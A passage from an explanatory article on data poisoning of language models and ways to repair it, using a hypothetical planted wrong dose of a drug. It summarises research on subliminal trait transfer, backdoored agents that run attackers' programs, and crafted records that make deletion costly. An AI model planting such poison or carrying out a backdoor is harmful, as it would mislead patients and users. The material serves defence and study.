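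Researchers still dispute how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. If that is right, the effect may matter little when a developer trains all the weights. The results for OpenAI's models don't settle the question, because the company doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

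### Filters that find nothing to remove

If a trait can pass through lists of numbers, inspecting the content of generated data may not stop it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested this with ordinary sentences. A teacher that preferred a certain animal paraphrased text on other subjects, and strict checks removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 19.1 percentage points, and by 18.1 points when the paraphrased text contradicted that preference. The teacher and student were again the same model.

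Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that neither filtering nor paraphrasing generated data reliably prevented a bias from passing to the student, even when the teacher and student came from different model families. This weakens the case for relying on the shared-base condition.

Defences that act during training have a different weakness. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes existing methods that work only if the developer already knows which trait to block. It also cites evidence that a trait can disappear when the system prompt in testing differs from the one in training, so a tester who used the wrong prompt could miss it. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student model sometimes picked up a related trait more strongly than the teacher model's own. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald might produce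 a student that favoured another shade of green. Testing only for the original trait could miss the related one.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed traits through several generations of models. Where a trait reached the first student, it weakened only slowly afterwards.

A student may acquire a teacher's trait without seeing the teacher's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model with a trait only scored the student's answers, yet the student still sometimes acquired the trait. The researchers didn't detect any transfer when they built the judge on a different model. This supports the earlier concern about reusing a reward model built from the poisoned weights, though the transfer was inconsistent across traits.

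Most of these studies concern preferences, such as a favourite animal, which affect many answers a little. The dose of orvalin is a single fact and may not pass through unrelated text. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites work in which backdoors transferred, so the effect isn't limited to preferences. Retraining from fresh starting weights should prevent the original form of the effect, because the new model doesn't share a base with the old one. Given the results of Draganov and colleagues, it would still be safer not to train the new model on the old one's output.

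### A quarter of the web's pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much AI-written text a new crawl would collect. The study sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that about 24% of pages in the latest snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

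Programs that detect AI-written text make many mistakes, so the share they flag isn't the true share. If a detector flags a share $A$ of all pages, catches a share $r$ of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the true share is

$$\frac{A-f}{r-f}$$

For example, it is 7.4% when $A = 10\%$, $r = 85\%$ and $f = 4\%$. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version that allows error rates to differ by language, length and type of site. They estimated false alarms partly from pages collected before 2022, when very little text was AI-written. Their corrected estimates for 2019 still range from 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how well connected the sites are, so the 2026 figure could be a few percentage points too high.

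The share varies a lot across the web:

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most connected sites | 11.6% |
| Least connected sites | 27.5% |

Nearly four-fifths of the increase since 2021 came from the two least connected groups of sites, which include small businesses and personal pages. These sites probably have few readers who would notice a wrong dose.

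The 24% includes pages whose human authors used AI to tidy the grammar, and even a fully AI-written page may be accurate, so the figure doesn't measure how much text is false. It also describes the raw crawl, before a developer's filters remove most of it. But AI-written text is difficult to filter out. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies of collapse give no way to decide whether an unlabelled corpus is safe to use. Collapsing language models can also stay fluent while getting facts wrong, so a filter that scores writing quality would miss the errors.

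### Old corpus or new crawl

Text from before the mass use of language models avoids most of this problem. Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers need continued access to such text, and that those who collected it early have an advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the leading AI companies already hold such text. Common Crawl has also published its archives since 2008, so anyone with enough storage can get some of it.

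An old archive still contains old errors, such as the microscopy phrase. It also lacks recent information, so a model trained only on text from before 2022 would have no information about a drug approved in 2025.

For the orvalin developer, the main danger in a newer crawl is its own model's answers. At the rate assumed earlier, 20 wrong answers a day, the model gave about 4,800 in the eight months before the pharmacist's report. If users published 2% of them, in blog posts or on pharmacy websites, there are now 96 more false pages. Their wording differs from that of the original 250, and they appear on sites the attacker never touched. If the developer deletes the original 250 from a new crawl and misses the rest, $\alpha$ is 250/346, or about 0.72.

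The old corpus has none of these 96 pages, because the crawler collected it in March and the developer released the model in December. Retraining on that corpus without the 250 pages would keep out both the attacker's text and the model's repetitions of it. The new model would have no information about events after March. If the developer adds newer text to fix this, it has to search that text for orvalin again, including pages that were not meant to deceive anyone.

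## What can be done when a full retrain is out of reach?

Many organisations that find a false fact in their model can't pay for a second training run, and those that can may not want to wait six months for the result. Some cheaper repairs repeat only part of the training. Others leave the weights unchanged and are meant to keep the error from reaching users.

### Going back to a checkpoint

Developers save checkpoints during a long training run so that a hardware failure doesn't force them to start again. If all the bad records came after a checkpoint, the developer can also undo the poisoning by loading that checkpoint, removing the bad records from the later data, and continuing training. This counts as exact unlearning because the checkpoint's weights were trained only on clean batches, so a clean run could have reached exactly the same weights.

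How much it saves depends on when the first bad record came up. If $K$ records lie at random positions in a run that uses each document once, the share of the run before the first one is, on average,

$$\frac{1}{K+1}$$

For the 250 orvalin pages, this is 0.4%. The chance that the first 1% of the run contains none of them is $0.99^{250}$, or 8%.

| Position of the 250 pages in training | What the developer has to repeat |
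|---|---|
| Post-training only | Post-training |
| Last 10% of pretraining | Up to 10% of pretraining, then post-training |
| Scattered through all of pretraining | About 99.6% of pretraining, then post-training |

Developers usually shuffle their pretraining data, so poison from the web tends to be spread through the whole run, leaving few if any clean checkpoints to return to. Returning to an earlier checkpoint works much better for data that arrived as a batch, such as a contractor's fine-tuning examples. The developer can go back to the checkpoint saved before that batch was used and resume training without any of it. Any poison from before the checkpoint stays in the model.

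### Twenty models instead of one

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a training method that makes later deletions cheaper. They call it SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. Split the data at random into shards, with each record in only one of them.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange between the models.
3. To answer a question, run all the models and combine their answers, for example by majority vote.
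4. To delete a record, retrain only the model whose shard contained it.

With 20 shards, each model would train on 5 million of the 100 million documents in the orvalin corpus. Deleting one false page would mean repeating a twentieth of the training. But if $K$ bad pages fall at random into $S$ shards, the expected share of the training to repeat is about

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^K$$

| Bad pages, scattered at random | Share of training to repeat with 20 shards |
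|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 250 | More than 99.99% |

With 250 pages, the chance that even one shard avoids retraining is about one in 18,500. In tests by Bourtoule and colleagues, sharding stopped saving time once there were more than about three deletions per shard. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) also lists simultaneous deletions from several shards among SISA's weaknesses.

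The "sliced" part of the method builds checkpoints into each shard. The program trains on the first slice of the shard, saves the weights, adds the second slice, trains on both, saves again, and so on. To delete a record, it goes back to the weights saved before that record's slice came in. The later stages take longest because they use the most data, so with $R$ slices the average cost of one deletion is still

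$$\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{3R}$$

of retraining the shard. Slicing therefore makes a single deletion at most 1.5 times as fast on average. It would hardly help with the orvalin pages. Each shard would have 12 or 13 of them, the first usually in an early slice, and the saving would be about 1%.

The main problem is that records are split among the shards at random, and a developer could split them differently. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping records that people are likely to ask to have deleted, so that most requests affect the same few shards. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) applies SISA to removing a whole class of images, and uses structured subsets to confine retraining to certain parts of the model. For poison, the natural grouping is by source. If all the pages from one website or contractor go into one shard, removing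 a bad source means retraining only that shard's model, however many records the source supplied. Grouping also limits the damage before anyone notices the poison, because a single model that has learned 50 mg can't outvote 19 that haven't. An attacker could defeat this by spreading the pages over many unrelated sites.

SISA can make a model much less accurate, depending on the task. Using 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues deleted 8 records from a set of shopping data and 18 from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The repairs were 4.63 and 2.45 times as fast as full retraining, and the models lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the repair after 39 deletions was only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and the share of pictures with the right label among the model's top five answers fell by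 19.45 percentage points. Accuracy probably fell this much because each ImageNet shard has only about 64 pictures per class, compared with about 3,000 for SVHN.

Training a large language model would probably be closer to training on ImageNet. Each of the 20 models would be trained on only about 88 of the 1,750 accurate documents on orvalin, and rarer drugs might appear in only a few shards or none. The company would also have to run 20 models for every question. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy by starting from a shared model pretrained on ImageNet and using SISA only for the next stage, training on CIFAR-100. With ten shards, top-five accuracy was less than 1 point below that of an unsharded model. A language-model developer could do the same with fine-tuning data, but this wouldn't help with poison in the shared pretrained model.

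According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), SISA's guarantee of an exact match with retraining also requires that the choice of deletions not depend on the models already published. Poisoning cases tend to break this condition. The orvalin developer, for example, is searching for these pages because of what its model answered. The paper restores a guarantee for such cases by drawing the shards independently of each other, so that a record may be in several. Losing the exact match probably matters little for a false dose, since the models the developer keeps never trained on the deleted pages.

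### Data that is expensive to delete

An attacker may want the repair itself to be slow. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2021) describes an attacker who contributes slightly altered records to a training set and later asks the company to erase them, as privacy law may allow. The records are meant to force the company to retrain from scratch, and they don't make the model less accurate.

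The target was a method called certified removal, which works for simple linear models. For each deletion it adjusts the weights with a Newton step, about 1,000 times as fast as retraining. Every such step leaves a small error, so the program keeps a running upper limit on the total:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \gamma\,\lVert X\rVert\,\lVert\Delta w\rVert\,\lVert X\Delta w\rVert$$

Here $X$ is the remaining data, $\Delta w$ is the adjustment to the weights, and $\gamma$ is a constant that depends on the loss. Random noise added during training hides small errors. Once $\beta$ is too large for the noise to hide, the program retrains from scratch and resets $\beta$ to zero. The attacker alters each record so that deleting it raises $\beta$ as much as possible.

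| Data | Quick deletions before a retrain, ordinary records | Quick deletions before a retrain, attacker's records |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ten classes | 71.6 | 18.5 |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 132 | 8.15 |
| Clothing pictures | 119 | 38.9 |
| Motion-sensor readings | 42.2 | 8.95 |

For the 3s and 8s, the average computation needed for a deletion rose from about 0.9% of a full retrain to about 11%. An attacker without access to the company's data did almost as well using similar pictures. The company could defend against the attack with more noise or stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights), but these generally made the model less accurate.

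Marchant and colleagues tested only linear models and didn't attack SISA. Judging by the shard arithmetic, SISA seems to have a similar weakness, which someone could exploit without carefully altering any data. If one person deleted 60 accounts in the same week, a company with 20 randomly filled shards would have to repeat about 95% of its training.

### Unlearning first, then training a fresh copy

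The repairs described so far require knowing which records are bad, or at least which batch they came in. A method from 2025 requires only examples of what should be removed from the model. It starts with ordinary unlearning, which often hides material without removing it, and then uses distillation, which trains a new model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one (the teacher).

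In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first showed why the new model matters. They trained a small, 100-million-weight language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second one on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs were almost identical to those of the English-only model, even on Korean text, which is as good as unlearning can look from outputs alone. But when they trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one relearned it much faster. A new model with random starting weights, trained to match the same English-only outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

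In practice nobody has the clean model to copy, so the researchers used an unlearned model as the teacher. They tried three unlearning methods on two unwanted skills, Korean and arithmetic involving multiplication and division. In every case the student resisted relearning better than its teacher, and in some cases it came close to a model retrained on filtered data. The student's quality depended on the teacher's. One method left the teacher with only 62% accuracy on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep, compared with 80% for the best method, and that teacher's student was also easier to retrain on multiplication.

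Training a student from random weights costs about as much as retraining, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher:

$$w_{\text{start}} = (1-\rho)\,w_{\text{unlearned}} + \rho\,b\,N$$

$N$ is random noise and $b$ sets its strength. At $\rho = 0$ the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, and at $\rho = 1$ none of the teacher's weights remain. Damaging the weights more made the unwanted skill harder to recover, but the repair took longer. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the compute that retraining did and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

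The saving in compute may be smaller than this, because the researchers counted training steps, and each step also has to run the teacher on the same text. By the usual estimate, running the teacher adds two operations per weight to the six that training takes, so 60–80% of the steps would need about 80–107% of the computation. The saving in search effort is more convincing, because the student learns to match the teacher's predictions instead of the text on the page. If a leaflet that the search missed begins "The correct dose of orvalin is" and the unlearned teacher predicts "5 mg", the student learns 5 mg even though the leaflet gives 50.

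Nobody has tested unlearning followed by distillation on a planted error. In one experiment, Korean made up half of the training text, while the orvalin pages are one document in 400,000. The student would also copy any mistake that unlearning had missed, such as a wrong dose in discharge letters. Whether it copied an unknown backdoor would probably depend on whether the distillation text contained the trigger.

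The method worked less well on a more realistic model. In Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights, it made knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons harder to recover, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.88%. Other methods had a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original corpus.

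### Leaving the weights alone

A developer can still change the system around the model while a repair is under way, or if it can't afford one. NIST (2025) advises developers to treat a model as an untrusted component and to design the application so that bad output can do less harm.

| Measure | Harm it can stop | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Checking answers before users see them | False claims that the checker recognises | Errors outside the checker's knowledge or in a form it misses |
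| Correcting the lookup source | Wrong answers when the model consults the source and follows it | Wrong answers without a lookup, or when the model ignores the source |
| Limiting what an agent may do | Dangerous actions, such as running a downloaded program | False statements, and misuse of the actions it may still take |
| Withdrawing the model | All further harm through the developer's own service | Answers that people have already published or acted on |

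A check for a single known error can be very simple, such as holding back any answer that mentions orvalin and a dose other than 5 mg. Catching errors nobody has found yet would require a broader check, like the knowledge-graph check for medical answers. A second language model could also do the checking, but NIST warns that such detectors may fail in the same cases as the model they monitor.

Limiting what a model can do works better against backdoors than against false facts. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, a poisoned agent downloaded and ran a program from the attacker's website. If the agent can reach only a short list of approved addresses, the download fails even if the operator doesn't know the trigger. Similarly, a pharmacist can be required to approve any prescription for orvalin that a model drafts, but this works only if the pharmacist knows the right dose.

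Withdrawing the model is the surest measure and the most disruptive for the people who rely on the service. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down immediately. This worked because the damage was obvious and the public used Tay only through Microsoft's service.

A developer that has published its weights can't do the same, and none of the measures in the table applies to a downloaded copy unless the person running it adopts them. The developer can publish corrected weights and a warning that includes the hash of the faulty file, so that users can check whether they have it. But a hospital that fine-tuned the model has a file with a different hash, and may not remember which version it started from.

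### What official texts ask for

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, is mainly about keeping poison out. It recommends that organisations:

- keep a signed record of where data came from, in a database that allows additions but no silent changes;
- sign the original data and every later revision;
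- check the database's certificate before each training run, and stop the run and audit the data if the check fails;
- ask suppliers of datasets and models to certify that they contain no known compromised data.

These steps protect data after it is collected, so they wouldn't have caught the orvalin pages, which were false before the crawler reached them. The guidance also suggests trusting web material only if it appears on many different sites, but 250 pages spread over enough sites would pass that test.

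Two other pieces of its advice don't fit the experiments well. It recommends outnumbering the poisoned examples with good data, but says this doesn't apply to a model that is already trained. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, more clean data during pretraining didn't stop 250 documents from planting a backdoor, while later training on clean examples removed some backdoors. The guidance also says that slow changes in a model's performance probably come from changing conditions and abrupt ones from an attack. But a model poisoned in pretraining gives the false dose from its first day in use, so there is no change to notice.

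NIST's taxonomy, a non-binding reference work, describes targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against and recommends access controls and records of where data came from. For a model with a known backdoor, it lists retraining as one option, along with fine-tuning and pruning (removing some of the network's neurons or weights).

For high-risk systems, Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks on the training data, which it calls data poisoning. It doesn't prescribe a full retrain or any other particular repair.

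Authorities have gone further in privacy cases. The UK's data protection regulator wrote in draft guidance in 2020 that erasing personal data may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with a Californian company it had accused of deceiving users about facial recognition in a photo-storage app. Marchant and colleagues cite the settlement as a case of deletion extending to trained models. Such FTC orders deal with data that a company obtained or used unlawfully. The photos were genuine, and the order offers no precedent for a model that has learned a false dose from public web pages.

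### Records that shorten a later repair

A developer can prepare for a partial repair only before training ends. It must keep every version of the dataset in the form the model trained on, with a hash for each document. When someone finds a false document, the hash shows which other versions include the same file and which models trained on it. A hash won't match a reworded copy, so the developer also needs to keep the text itself and a note of its source.

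The order of training matters as much. A log of the training step for each of 100 million documents, at 8 bytes each, takes up less than a gigabyte. The developer needs this log to look up when the first orvalin page came in and which checkpoint came before it, and otherwise has to guess or start from the beginning.

A checkpoint takes more room than the weights alone because it should also include the optimiser's running averages. At a typical size of about 14 bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a model with 8 billion weights is 112 gigabytes, and a hundred of them take about 11 terabytes. Storing them costs little compared with the training run.

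These records are more useful if the developer also plans the order of the data. Suppose the developer had saved all text published since the start of the year for the last 10% of pretraining. The orvalin pages went online in January, so they would all have come after the 90% checkpoint, and the repair would require repeating only the last tenth of pretraining, plus post-training. Older poison would still be spread through the first 90%, and the developer would have to test whether training on the newest text last makes the model worse in other ways.
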